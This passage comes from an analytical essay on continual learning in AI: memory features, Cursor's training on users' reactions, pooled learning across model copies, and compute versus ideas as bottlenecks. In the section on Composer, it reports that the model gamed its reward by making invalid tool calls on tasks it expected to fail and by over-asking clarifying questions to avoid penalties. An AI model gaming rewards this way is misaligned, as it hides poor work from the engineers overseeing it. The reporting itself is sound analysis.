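The median gain across all 17 combinations was 5.3 points. Even with the second try, Opus 5 completed all five assignments in only 28 of the 120 tasks. The exam did not include GPT-6 Astra, so the best systems of late 2026 may do better.

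These gains are not a measure of continual learning, because a second attempt would help an agent that forgot everything afterwards. To isolate the effect of memory, one has to give the same model the same tasks with and without its accumulated notes:

gain from memory = score with notes − score after clearing them

*Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that it didn't compare agents with and without memory. An agent can also reopen files from earlier assignments, so the exam partly tests how well it handles a long project. The experiments by Tablan and Cheng and their colleagues do include agents without memory, so they are better evidence of learning, although their tasks are narrower.

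The exam also reports no human scores, so it can't show whether people would improve more from one assignment to the next. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) is better suited to that question. It tests people and models over repeated rounds of unfamiliar games, and includes agents that forget each round before the next begins.

With feedback, the same six models passed an average of 28.2% of assignments in the Hermes-Agent harness and 16.8% in the OpenClaw harness. The harnesses differ in more than memory, but the comparison shows how much a system can improve without any change to its weights.

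### What products remember

Since 2024, ChatGPT has had saved memories, which OpenAI describes as details that users ask ChatGPT to remember or that it saves as useful context. In April 2025 the company added a background process called "dreaming", which collects useful information from past chats. Unlike the dreaming Patel proposed, this process changes ChatGPT's notes rather than the model's weights.

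*Dreaming V3 and the Codex CLI Memory Stack* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI began releasing a new version of ChatGPT's memory on 4 June 2026. The new version is meant to keep notes up to date. In OpenAI's example, a note that a user is planning a party for next Saturday has to change once Saturday has passed. In the company's own tests, reported in Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, recall of facts rose from 67.9% to 82.8% between 2025 and 2026, following of preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and accuracy over time from 52.2% to 75.1%. These figures show that ChatGPT remembers its users better, but they don't show whether it gets better at their work.

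Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, keeps notes that are closer to lessons. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, Codex can carry recurring workflows, project conventions and known pitfalls from one session to another. OpenAI advises teams to put rules that must always apply in a separate instructions file, which makes sense if an agent can miss a note. An add-on described in OpenAI's *Chronicle* writes memories from what appears on the user's screen and stores them as text files on their computer. Anthropic's Claude Cowork also has built-in procedures for saving memories and skills, according to *Continual Learning Exam*.

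Users have also had notes turn up where they don't belong, the problem that Cheng and colleagues measured. In *ChatGPT release notes*, Willison (2025) described a setting that keeps a project's memories separate from all other chats as the feature he had most wanted. The setting is a coarse way of keeping one set of lessons for each kind of task, and the user has to do the sorting.

### Learning or better instructions

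With fixed weights, these systems can count as learning only in the broader sense, which requires lasting gain, retention and transfer.

The bank agent meets the first condition because it did better in new conversations using notes it wrote itself. But most of the improvement depended on someone supplying the correct actions after each failure, so the agent was often rewriting answers it had been given as instructions. It worked out much less for itself when it was told only whether it had succeeded.

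Even when the weights are fixed, a bad note can stop a model from using a skill it still has. The shared rule for boundary faults did this in six of the eight runs. In the bank, the damage was small. Of the 13 tasks that Mistral Large could sometimes solve without memory, it still solved 10 with corrections and 11 with verdicts, and the few losses could be due to chance. Retention therefore depends on giving the agent each note only where it applies.

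Transfer is the weakest of the three. The boundary rule helped with new programs that had the same kind of fault, so the agent had learned more than a list of answers. But the rule made the agent worse at several other kinds of fault, and lessons from one banking task helped little with the next. These results suggest that an assistant could learn to handle leased coffee machines after a correction about leased vans, but they give no reason to expect that a year of such notes would make it better at a kind of bookkeeping it had never done.

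It is unclear whether notes will matter less as models improve. *LifeMem* (2026) found that stored experience helped weaker models more. Cheng and colleagues saw no clear benefit when they repeated their experiment with a stronger model, which already scored 0.909 without learning. In the bank experiment, however, the stronger model gained 14.9 points and the weaker one 10.6. This is probably because a stronger model needs less advice about common bugs but still has to learn a particular bank's rules.

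In Patel's saxophone lesson, each new child gets better notes but has never played the instrument. Mistral Large's failures resemble this, because it had the right rules and still failed. Sonnet used its notes much better and solved 48 of the 97 tasks by the fourth attempt. Training the weights might have helped Mistral more, as it did for a small model in CLaaS that gained nothing from examples in context. But Tablan and colleagues didn't compare their notes with weight updates, and CLaaS tested examples instead of written rules, so neither experiment shows which method would work better for a frontier model.

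## Whether learning from deployment could lead to superintelligence

The discussion so far has been about one assistant learning one job, such as the bakery's bookkeeping. But a developer can run millions of copies of the same model in different jobs, and might be able to combine what they learn. The claim that deployment leads to superintelligence depends on this combined learning.

### A mind that can learn any job

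Sutskever's definition of superintelligence starts from a criticism of the term AGI. He told Patel that people adopted the term in reaction to "narrow AI", such as programs that could only play chess, so it came to mean a machine that can do everything. Pretraining strengthened this idea because it improved models at every task at once. Sutskever thinks the term and pretraining both led people to set too high a standard. By that standard, a human being isn't an AGI, because people have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge, and learn what they need as they go.

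The system he would release is therefore like an eager 15-year-old who is a great student but knows very little. It would take a job as a programmer or a doctor and learn by trial and error. It would be superintelligent in how well it learned, so its makers could tell little from testing it on release day.

Patel saw two ways such a learner could become superintelligent. It might become good enough at AI research to improve its own learning algorithm. Or its copies might learn every job in the economy at the same time and pool what they learned. The pooled model would be functionally superintelligent even if nobody had changed its design, because no person can do every job and people can't merge their minds.

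Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes how the pooling might work, following a suggestion by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Agents would do paid work, then bring what they had learned back to a "hive mind" model, which would absorb it in batches by distillation. Each agent could be a specialist, with a common core of reasoning ability and the knowledge its job required.

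### Experience instead of human data

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) draw on the history of reinforcement learning to make a similar argument, that imitating people can make a system competent at many things but probably can't make it superhuman at most of them. Silver led DeepMind's work on Go, where programs found strategies that no human had taught them.

They illustrate the limits of imitation by imagining an agent trained on human reasoning from earlier periods. Five thousand years ago, it would have learned to explain physical events by spirits, and 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People replaced each way of thinking by testing it against the world, which an agent that only imitates them can't do.

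The same reasoning applies to rewards. An expert who judges a cake recipe by reading it can reward only what they already appreciate. If someone bakes the cake and reports how it tastes, the assistant can discover a recipe that the expert would have rejected. Silver and Sutton call the taste report a grounded reward because it comes from the consequences of an action. They suggest that a neural network could choose the right measurements for each user's goal. For a user who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, and adjust the combination if the user was unhappy with the results. A small amount of human feedback would then direct a large amount of automatic learning.

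The main recent example in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" is AlphaProof, the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated another 100 million, 1,000 times as many, by working with a program that checks proofs.

AlphaProof is good evidence for learning from experience but weak evidence for learning from deployment. It could attempt the same theorem any number of times and get a reliable verdict each time, and most jobs lack that kind of repeatable task. The same may be true of Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence. It trains agents with no pretraining and no human data, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, a page by Sequoia Capital, one of its investors. The page describes learning purely from an environment, which could be a simulation.

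Sutton's more recent argument for learning in the real world is the "big world hypothesis", as he and Javed call it. They told Sequoia Capital that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge of it is always approximate and needs constant updating. If they are right, a laboratory can't finish training a model before deployment, however many training tasks it builds.

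Silver and Sutton also wrote that existing technology, with well-chosen algorithms, was already a sufficient foundation for agents that learn this way. But Sutskever thinks nobody yet knows how to build the learner he compares to a 15-year-old, and that doing so will require a better understanding of generalisation.

### What only deployment reveals

Patel estimates that 30–50% of a laboratory's computing power goes to inference, which means running finished models for users. In the second of his June 2026 essays for Dwarkesh Podcast, he calls this a waste, because none of that computation improves the model. He compares the model to a brilliant graduate student who keeps getting more case studies and has never been allowed an internship. "Waste" is too strong, since the computation serves paying customers. His main point is that only use reveals what goes on inside the organisations that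 employ a model, what they want from it and which mistakes it tends to make there.

The experience of Cursor, the code editor company, supports him. It trains its coding agent, Composer, mainly in simulated programming environments. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that Cursor can reproduce a programmer's computer quite faithfully, but that the programmer is much harder to simulate. A model that plays the user makes its own errors, and Composer would learn from those too. Programming is probably the easiest office job to simulate, so the problem should be worse for sales or management.

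Still, a developer can benefit from what users do without training on it. Engineers can read failures and build training tasks to correct them, as the makers of training environments already do. Learning from deployment would remove the engineers from this process, which matters most for the thousands of small faults that nobody would pay an engineer to fix.

### Products that train on their users' reactions

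Cursor Tab, the feature that suggests a programmer's next edit, is the clearest working example. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how Cursor turns acceptances and rejections into a reward. Suppose the company wants the model to show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. It can give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and zero for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

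0.75 · p − 0.25 · (1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximises its reward shows no suggestion when p is lower. The real reward also depends on the length of the suggestion and on jumps to other parts of the code.

The method is on-policy, so after each change to the weights Cursor needs new reactions to the new version. It took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step. At 400 million requests a day, that is 25 to 33 million requests per step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted a 28% larger share of them. Multiplying the two gives

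0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01

Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before but had fewer bad ones to reject, so the model may have mostly learned when not to make a suggestion.

Composer is a harder case because it carries out whole tasks instead of predicting the next edit. By March 2026, Cursor was training it on users' reactions as well. In each cycle, the company collected billions of tokens from real use, converted what users did next into rewards, adjusted all the weights and ran tests to check that the model hadn't got worse. Cursor could release a new version about every five hours. It compared an improved version of Composer 1.5 with the old one by giving each to different users. The improved version's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, its users were 3.13% less likely to send a dissatisfied reply, and it responded 10.3% faster.

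These are small gains for such a large amount of data. Jackson and colleagues describe the feedback as noisy, so the software needs large batches to make any progress. They report only one comparison, which leaves it unclear whether the gains continue. Coding agents also get unusually quick feedback, since most users respond within an hour. The team expects future agents to work alone for longer, with users responding less often but judging a complete result.

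Composer also found two ways to raise its reward without doing better work. Cursor at first discarded any example containing an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make one on tasks it would probably fail, which let it avoid the penalty. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. The engineers corrected the reward both times. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is easier to detect with real users than in a simulation, because people who want their work done will complain. That is plausible for obvious failures, but users can't complain about faults they haven't noticed, and the engineers caught the excess of questions by monitoring how often the model edited code. If programmers keep an edit that contains a hidden bug, the reward makes similar edits more likely.

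A later version, Composer 2.5, rivals Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at programming at a much lower price, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. This doesn't show how much users' reactions contributed, because Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, a capable open model by the Chinese company Moonshot, and also trained in simulated environments. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that developer feedback guided a new model for its Copilot assistant. Users accepted 12% more of that model's suggestions, but the feedback may have guided engineers without being used as training data.

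Some companies now sell the same kind of training to others. Inc. Russia reports that a start-up called Trajectory has raised $45 million at a valuation of $300 million. A customer takes an open model, connects Trajectory's platform to its work applications and collects data on how well the model does, and the platform then retrains the model automatically. The legal AI company Harvey uses the platform to teach models the details of contract analysis, and Rogo uses it to teach them to value businesses. Learning these tasks is much closer to learning a particular profession than learning to predict edits is. The report gives no measurements of how much the models improve.

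The evidence therefore supports a modest form of the premise. Companies can train on users' reactions within hours and measurably improve their product. Cursor's product improved at a task it had already been trained for, using feedback from millions of people on that same task, whereas Sutskever's 15-year-old would have to learn a new occupation.

### A million copies at work

A simple calculation shows how much pooling could make up for slow learning. The numbers are only an illustration. Suppose a million copies of a model each work eight hours a day, which gives eight million hours of experience. Suppose also that they work in 1,000 occupations, with equal numbers in each, and that the model needs 1,000 times as much practice as a person to learn the same thing. In each occupation the pooled model then advances by

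(1,000,000 × 8) ÷ (1,000 × 1,000) = 8 hours a day,

measured in hours of human practice. That is the pace of one full-time learner. The result is very sensitive to both assumptions:

| Practice needed, compared with a person | Daily progress if spread over 1,000 occupations | Daily progress if spread over 100 occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 times | 0.08 hours | 0.8 hours |
| 1,000 times | 8 hours | 80 hours |
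| 100 times | 80 hours | 800 hours |
| 10 times | 800 hours | 8,000 hours |

At eight hours a day and 250 working days a year, the model would take five years to gain 10,000 hours of practice in every occupation. If it needed only 100 times as much practice as a person, it would take six months. If it needed 100,000 times as much, which is roughly the ratio for language in pretraining, it would take 500 years. Even with a million copies, whether the argument works on a relevant timescale therefore depends on sample efficiency.

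Even in the slow case, five years at the pace of a single learner would give the model the practice of an experienced worker in 1,000 occupations, which no person has ever had. It wouldn't necessarily surpass the best people in any of them. Its advantage would be the ability to combine them, for example by designing a medical device with the knowledge of a surgeon, an engineer and a patent lawyer. Whether this counts as surpassing people at nearly all intellectual work depends on how much of that work benefits from combining fields.

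The calculation is too generous in assuming that everything a copy learns is useful to the other copies in its occupation. A lot of what people learn at work is specific to one employer. Patel recalls a dinner at which a biologist said that her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and a model could easily be trained to do it. Patel thought the researcher had missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides in its own way, and nobody will build a training pipeline for one laboratory's dots and another for its next small task.

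For knowledge of this kind the copies can't share the burden. A single copy gets eight hours of experience a day, and if it needs 1,000 times as much practice as a person, it advances by

8 hours ÷ 1,000 ≈ 29 seconds a day,

or about two hours in a working year. So pooling can turn a slow learner into a fast one for what is common to an occupation, such as how to read a contract, but it does nothing for what is peculiar to one firm. For that, the model has to learn from little data, either in its context or by a better method of changing its weights. This is why Patel, in his June 2026 essay for Dwarkesh Podcast, treats sample efficiency and continual learning as closely connected problems.

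The calculation may also be too pessimistic. Pretraining has already taught a released model most of what people have written about an occupation, so the model doesn't start as a beginner. Lessons from one occupation might help in others, which would have the same effect as spreading the hours over fewer occupations.

### Merging the lessons

Adding up hours also assumes that one model can retain all the lessons. If two bakeries use the same assistant, and one leases its vans while the other owns them, the first bakery's bookkeeper may correct "equipment" to "rent" while the second's corrects "rent" to "equipment". If the shared model learns only the corrections, they cancel out. It has to learn that the right category depends on whether the firm leases or owns its vans, which it can do only if the records include that information.

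Experiments have hardly tested merging on this scale. In the weight-changing experiments described earlier, models learned at most three separate skills in sequence, and combining the experience of 1,000 occupations would be a far larger task. Even among software faults, a rule that was correct for one kind did harm when an agent applied it to other kinds.

In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's engineers argue that weights have finite capacity, so a model that devotes all of it to software engineering is better at the job and cheaper to run than one that tries to do everything. The companies involved have an interest in specialised models, and Composer itself began as a general one. But the argument suggests that having many specialised models would be cheapest, and Patel's hive mind, with its specialised agents, already allows for this.

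Specialist models would weaken the claim that deployment creates a single superintelligent mind. A system that sends each question to the right specialist could still do every job, much as a large company can. But it might lose the ability to use a surgeon's and an engineer's knowledge in the same thought, which was the main reason to expect it to surpass people.

### Whether customers would allow it

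Pooling requires customers to let a developer train on their work, but the most valuable information is often what a firm least wants to share. A bookkeeper may not mind if other bakeries' assistants learn that leased equipment belongs under rent, though she would mind if they learned which supplier had given her a discount. A law firm that spends a year correcting an assistant would, in effect, also be training its rivals' assistant.

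Jackson and colleagues describe how Cursor collects users' reactions, but they do not say what those users have agreed to. Cursor needs much less from its users than the hive mind would, since it can get a useful reward from whether an edit stays in the code. Learning how an organisation works would require the content of its files and conversations.

Customers could instead train their own copies, as Trajectory's do. That makes permission much easier to get, because each firm can keep the benefit of its own corrections, but it also means that what the copies learn is no longer pooled. A compromise would be to share general lessons and keep the details private, which would require a reliable way to separate the two.

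If a tenth of customers gave permission, the pace in the illustration would drop from 8 hours of experience a day to 0.8. The loss could be greater in occupations such as law and medicine, where confidentiality matters most, and smaller in programming. A pooled model would then be much better at some jobs than others, and it wouldn't learn every job in the economy.

### Whether the gains compound

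If the number of copies and the amount of practice they need stay the same, the model in the illustration grows steadily, gaining eight hours of practice every day indefinitely. An explosion would require the learning to speed up later learning.

This could happen in two ways. A more capable model would attract more customers, who would run more copies and generate more experience. Or a model that had learned many jobs might learn the next one with less practice. Patel's picture of late 2027 relies on the second way. An agent trained on checkable tasks would learn first from similar real work, then from work similar to that, until it reached areas that no training environment covered. If the required practice halved every year, the model in the illustration would gain 10,000 hours in two and a half years instead of five. The cross-domain experiments with reinforcement learning only partly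 support the second way, since skills carried over well to subjects that pretraining had covered but poorly to others.

However, Patel himself expects diminishing returns. The first 1,000 copies working as consultants would each learn a great deal, the next 1,000 less, and he doubts that the millionth would see anything important that the others had missed. He suggests that the benefit might follow a power law in the number of copies. If, for example, the share of tasks a model gets wrong were proportional to n⁻⁰·³, where n is the number of copies it learns from, ten times as many copies would halve its errors. Each further halving would require ten times as much experience as the one before. The exponent is invented, and nobody has measured the real one.

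Patel's doubt seems reasonable for ordinary consultancy, but the millionth copy could matter more in jobs with rare and serious events. If an event happens once in a million working days, a million copies would encounter it about once a day, and a thousand copies about once every four years. A model that learned from all the copies could handle emergencies that most professionals never see.

Running more copies of an AI also doesn't make real-world results arrive sooner. Silver and Sutton point out that a new drug still needs real trials, however well an AI designed it, and they think this may naturally slow self-improvement. If a decision takes a year to show its results, a million copies can try a million variations in that year, but none can try a second idea based on those results until the year is over. Founding companies, raising children and running election campaigns are all slow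 to show results in this way. Learning from deployment should therefore be fastest on tasks where results come back within hours, and a laboratory can already simulate many of those.

### One leader or several

If experience did compound, the first company with a good learner might get far ahead of its competitors, as Patel suggested to Sutskever. The company would have the skills its copies had built up and could assign a copy to every job in the economy before anyone else had begun.

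Sutskever expected competition to prevent it. When one AI company has made an advance, others have rushed to produce something similar, and prices have fallen. He also expected companies to specialise. One might use a lot of computing power and experience to become very good at litigation, and a rival would rather choose another field than repeat that investment. Patel objected that a learner able to master any job has no need to specialise. Sutskever called this a valid argument and did not rebut it, but said his strong intuition was that things would not happen that way.

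A week later, Patel gave his own reasons to doubt that one laboratory would pull far ahead of the others. He expects continual learning to arrive gradually, as in-context learning did after GPT-3. One laboratory would get an early version to work, and others would copy it and slightly improve it. He thinks that if a complete solution appeared all at once, its owner would win outright. But earlier advantages that were expected to compound, such as having the most chatbot users, haven't stopped rivals from catching up. He suspects that poached staff, rumours and reverse engineering spread each advance.

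This argument has a gap, because a training method is easier to copy than the experience a model gains from deployment. A rival could learn how Cursor trains Composer from Cursor's published description and still lack the reactions of Cursor's users. The history of chatbots is also a poor precedent, since most chatbots have learned very little directly from their users. Rivals could recover some of the experience by distillation, which means training their own models on the leader's answers, but only for skills that the answers reveal.

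How much the head start matters again depends on whether gains compound. In the illustration, a company that begins six months early has 1,000 more hours of practice in every occupation. At first, that is the difference between a trained worker and a novice. After another five years, the leader has 11,000 hours and its rival has 10,000, a difference few customers would notice. With the invented power law, a company with twice as many copies as its rival would make about 19% fewer errors, enough to win customers but not to make the rival's product useless. A leader would keep widening its advantage only if its experience also made it learn faster. No product has shown this yet, so Patel's gradual picture fits the evidence better.

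### Scoring the forecasts

The people in this dispute have given dates, and some are close enough to check.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic | By early 2026 | Continual learning solved "in a satisfying way" | 2026 |
| Amodei | February 2026 | Good chance of solving it | By early 2028 |
| Patel | December 2025 | Laboratories release something they call continual learning | 2026 |
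| Patel | December 2025 | Learning as good as a person's | About 2030 to 2035 |
| Sutskever | November 2025 | A system that learns as well as a person, then becomes superhuman | About 2030 to 2045 |

Douglas's forecast, which Transformer reported, looks wrong as the year ends, though that depends on what counts as a satisfying solution, which he didn't define. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, told Transformer that a system with human-level learning would have to gather its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and absorb the results without overwriting old memories. No publicly known system does all of this. Anthropic may have an unreleased solution, but it is hard to call a solution satisfying if users can't try it.

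The more modest forecast in *Prosaic Continual Learning* has done better. It predicted that memory and notes would become quite useful over 2026 and 2027 as models got better at using them. The bank experiment gives this some support, although its lessons hardly carried over to new tasks. Someone who finds this kind of learning satisfying could give Douglas partial credit.

Patel's prediction for 2026 partly came true. OpenAI released a better memory for ChatGPT, but this only updates the notes it keeps, not the model itself. Cursor's training of Composer is closer to what he meant, though Cursor isn't one of the leading laboratories.

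He also expected that by 2030 laboratories would have made significant progress on continual learning and would be starting to earn hundreds of billions of dollars. By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI together already had sales of about $130 billion a year, nearly all from models with frozen weights. This counts against his view that revenue was low because models could not learn on the job, at least for revenue up to this level.

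Patel's June 2026 essay describes a bolder possibility for the end of 2027. An AI would work alongside someone for a week and get a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and the underlying model would absorb the lessons from the weeks that went well. Learning from use would by then be the main way AI improved. A single rating would be enough, because self-distillation would use it only to decide whether to learn from the week. The size of the improvement needed is a greater obstacle. In Cursor's published comparison, live training made Composer's edits only about 2% more likely to remain in the code. Within little more than a year, learning from use would have to improve AI more than everything laboratories do before release. Patel offers this as what continual learning might look like, so it is better read as a scenario than as a firm prediction.

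Sutskever's range of 5 to 20 years is too wide to test before 2030. He told Patel that present methods would "go some distance and then peter out", and that companies might earn stupendous revenue even after progress had stalled, so rising sales don't refute him. A frozen model would refute him if it learned an unfamiliar profession within its context as well as a person does, because he thinks that requires a principle of learning that present methods lack.

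## Whether new ideas or more compute now limit progress

Sutskever thinks a principle of learning is missing. Laboratories might find it by thinking harder, or they might need more compute (computing power) to test ideas. The bottleneck is whichever input would speed up progress most if laboratories had more of it.

Suppose a laboratory's researchers come up with 20 promising ideas a month, its computers can test ten, and one tested idea in ten works. The laboratory makes one advance a month. Doubling its compute would give it two, while doubling its ideas would add nothing. If it could test 40 ideas a month instead, more ideas would help and more compute would not. In practice, researchers who are short of compute can choose their experiments more carefully, and those with compute to spare can test ideas they would otherwise have dismissed. Ideas and compute can therefore both limit progress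 at the same time, and more of either helps somewhat.

### The ages of research and scaling

Sutskever told Patel that AI was in an age of research from about 2012 to 2020, when people tinkered and looked for interesting results. Then GPT-3 showed that scaling up the same recipe reliably produced a better model. Nearly every company did this from 2020 to 2025, and Sutskever said the field ended up with more companies than ideas.

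He accepted that compute was once the bottleneck. In the 1990s, he said, people had good ideas but only enough compute for demonstrations too small to convince anyone. By 2025 compute was abundant and the supply of text for pretraining was running out. He thought another hundredfold increase in scale would certainly make a difference, but doubted it would transform everything.

He pointed out that some famous ideas needed little compute. AlexNet, the image-recognition network he co-created in 2012, was trained on two graphics chips. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer used no more than 64 chips for any experiment, which he estimated was equivalent to about two chips from 2025. He concluded that a laboratory needs a lot of compute to build the best product, but not to show that an idea works.

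This matters to Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which had raised $3 billion at the time. Patel pointed out that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever replied that larger companies divide their compute among many products and lines of research, so the difference in compute for research is smaller than it looks.

But nobody could be sure at the start that AlexNet and the transformer would succeed. Patel objected that the transformer became the standard design only after people had tested it with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how SSI would know which idea was the next transformer if it had 50 of them. Sutskever answered that proving a truly different idea works shouldn't require the largest possible scale.

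### Ideas that look modest in small models

Research on algorithmic progress helps to test that answer. Algorithmic progress is the reduction, through better methods, in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. An early paper, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), estimated that by 2019 a network could match AlexNet with 44 times less training compute. The paper warns that this may greatly understate progress, because it counts only reductions in the compute needed for things networks could already do. Matching AlexNet with the methods of earlier decades might have taken an astronomical amount of compute, and the estimate leaves out the work that made AlexNet's performance feasible.

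For language, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months. Its main formula assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small model as in a large one. The researchers also tried formulas in which the savings could grow with scale, and concluded that any such growth was negligible.

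Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reached the opposite conclusion. They trained networks of different sizes with and without particular improvements, rather than relying only on published results. Many improvements saved little compute, but switching from the LSTM, an older design, to the transformer saved much more in large networks than in small ones. By their account, companies that kept building larger models have seen efficiency gains of tens of thousands of times, while developers of small models have gained far less.

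A made-up formula shows why this makes good ideas hard to recognise. Suppose a new design reduces the compute needed by a factor of

saving = (C/C₀)⁰·¹⁵

where C is the compute used for training and C₀ is the compute used in the smallest experiment. In that experiment the saving is 1, so the new design looks no better than the old one. With 1,000 times as much compute the saving is 2.8, and with a million times as much it is 7.9. A laboratory that ran only the smallest experiment would drop the idea. Gundlach and colleagues therefore think that a shortage of compute would slow the discovery of better methods as well as their use.

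This weakens Sutskever's argument, because the transformer, his example of a discovery that took little compute, is also the paper's main example of an idea whose value depends on scale. But it doesn't show that every test has to be enormous. In the made-up case, experiments with 10 and 100 times the smallest amount of compute would show savings of 1.4 and 2.0 times. A careful researcher would notice the trend, though she would need to test a range of sizes and have some confidence that the trend continued.

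*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the usual assumption about algorithms with an extreme alternative:

C = A · T

C = min(A, T) · T

Here C is a model's capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If A and T are both 100, both formulas give 10,000. Suppose a discovery raises A to 1,000. The usual formula then gives 100,000, but the alternative still gives 10,000, because there isn't enough compute to benefit from the discovery. Once T also reaches 1,000, both give a million. If the alternative formula is right, a burst of new ideas would have little effect until compute increased too.

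The paper also gives a reason to doubt that the second formula is a law of nature. Researchers may have found methods that suit large models because their employers were building large models. If compute had stopped growing, they might have looked for, and perhaps found, improvements that work at a fixed size.

### How far research can replace compute

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, applied it to AI research. If the two inputs have equal weight, the formula is

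F = (½ · Kᵖ + ½ · Lᵖ)^(1/p), with p = 1 − 1/σ

F is research output, K is compute for experiments and L is the amount of research work, whether people or machines do it. Suppose K and L both start at 1, and AI systems then greatly increase L while K stays the same:

| Elasticity (σ) | Output with 10 times the research work | Output with 1,000 times the research work |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 4.6 | about 330 |
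| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

When σ is above 1, enough clever work can make up for a shortage of compute. When it is below 1, progress soon reaches a ceiling. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra compute, as in the laboratory that could test only ten ideas a month.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ using data from four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries in those years, so a company that could easily replace researchers with compute should have shifted its spending towards compute. Their estimate of σ was about 2.6 when they measured K as all the compute available for research, but about zero when they measured K as the number of experiments a company could run on models as large as its leading ones.

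The answer depends on whether small experiments are enough to prove an idea, which Sutskever and Patel disagreed about. If they are, the estimate of 2.6 applies and new ideas can produce a lot of progress without more chips. If only experiments near the frontier count, compute is a hard limit on progress. Four companies are too small a sample to decide between these views, and companies don't publish exact figures for their research compute or staff.

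### What has happened since he spoke

If Sutskever was right that present methods would eventually stall, progress should slow at some point, but it hadn't by the autumn of 2026. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, the best model's score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. It rose by 17 points from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 a year. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level maths problems, the best score was about 5% in July 2025, and Astra got 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch AI corrected the set in between, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can't account for an improvement of that size.

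The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's 50% time horizon. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts the horizon at about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

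The last figure is very uncertain, because Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest tasks METR had. A rise from 3 hours to 12 is two doublings in six months, but METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours allows for anything from less than one doubling to more than four. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. METR later put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which is about as far as METR's tasks can measure.

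A 50% chance of success is also a low standard for work that matters. METR fits a curve to each model's results, which one can write as

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/H)ᵏ)

where t is the length of the task, H is the 50% horizon and k controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If k were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of 4 hours and a 95% horizon of only about 50 minutes. As long as k stays the same, all three grow at the same rate. METR's published 80% horizons have in fact risen about as fast as the 50% ones from a much lower level, as Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph*. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that there are no figures for 95% or 99%, although reliability is the main weakness of these models.

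Witkin's larger complaint is that the tasks are unrealistic. A program can score all of them, none involves working with or against other agents, and few penalise mistakes. Rapid progress on such tasks is good evidence that models are improving at well-defined software work, but much weaker evidence that they are improving at the messier work that Patel thinks requires learning on the job.

### What a steady trend can hide

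None of these trends shows whether progress came from scale, research or data. Suppose a company doubles its training compute twice in a year and its score rises by 15 points. Each doubling may have contributed 7.5 points, or each may have contributed 3, with the other 9 coming from better methods and data. If all the inputs keep growing at a steady rate, both accounts fit every year's results equally well. One can tell them apart only when some inputs speed up or slow down relative to the others.

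OpenAI has published figures that come close to such a case. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed how well the company's models predict text after pretraining alone in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that this is the best way to track AI progress. The measure is the loss, the penalty for wrong guesses, on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4.

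Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Over the same period, the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's models rose from 4 minutes to about 6 hours, a factor of 90. Nearly all of that improvement must have come from what happened after pretraining, mainly reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. This supports Sutskever's claim that scaling up pretraining was no longer producing large gains, at least at OpenAI. But researchers had found another method in reinforcement learning, which also uses a great deal of compute, and companies were already scaling it up.

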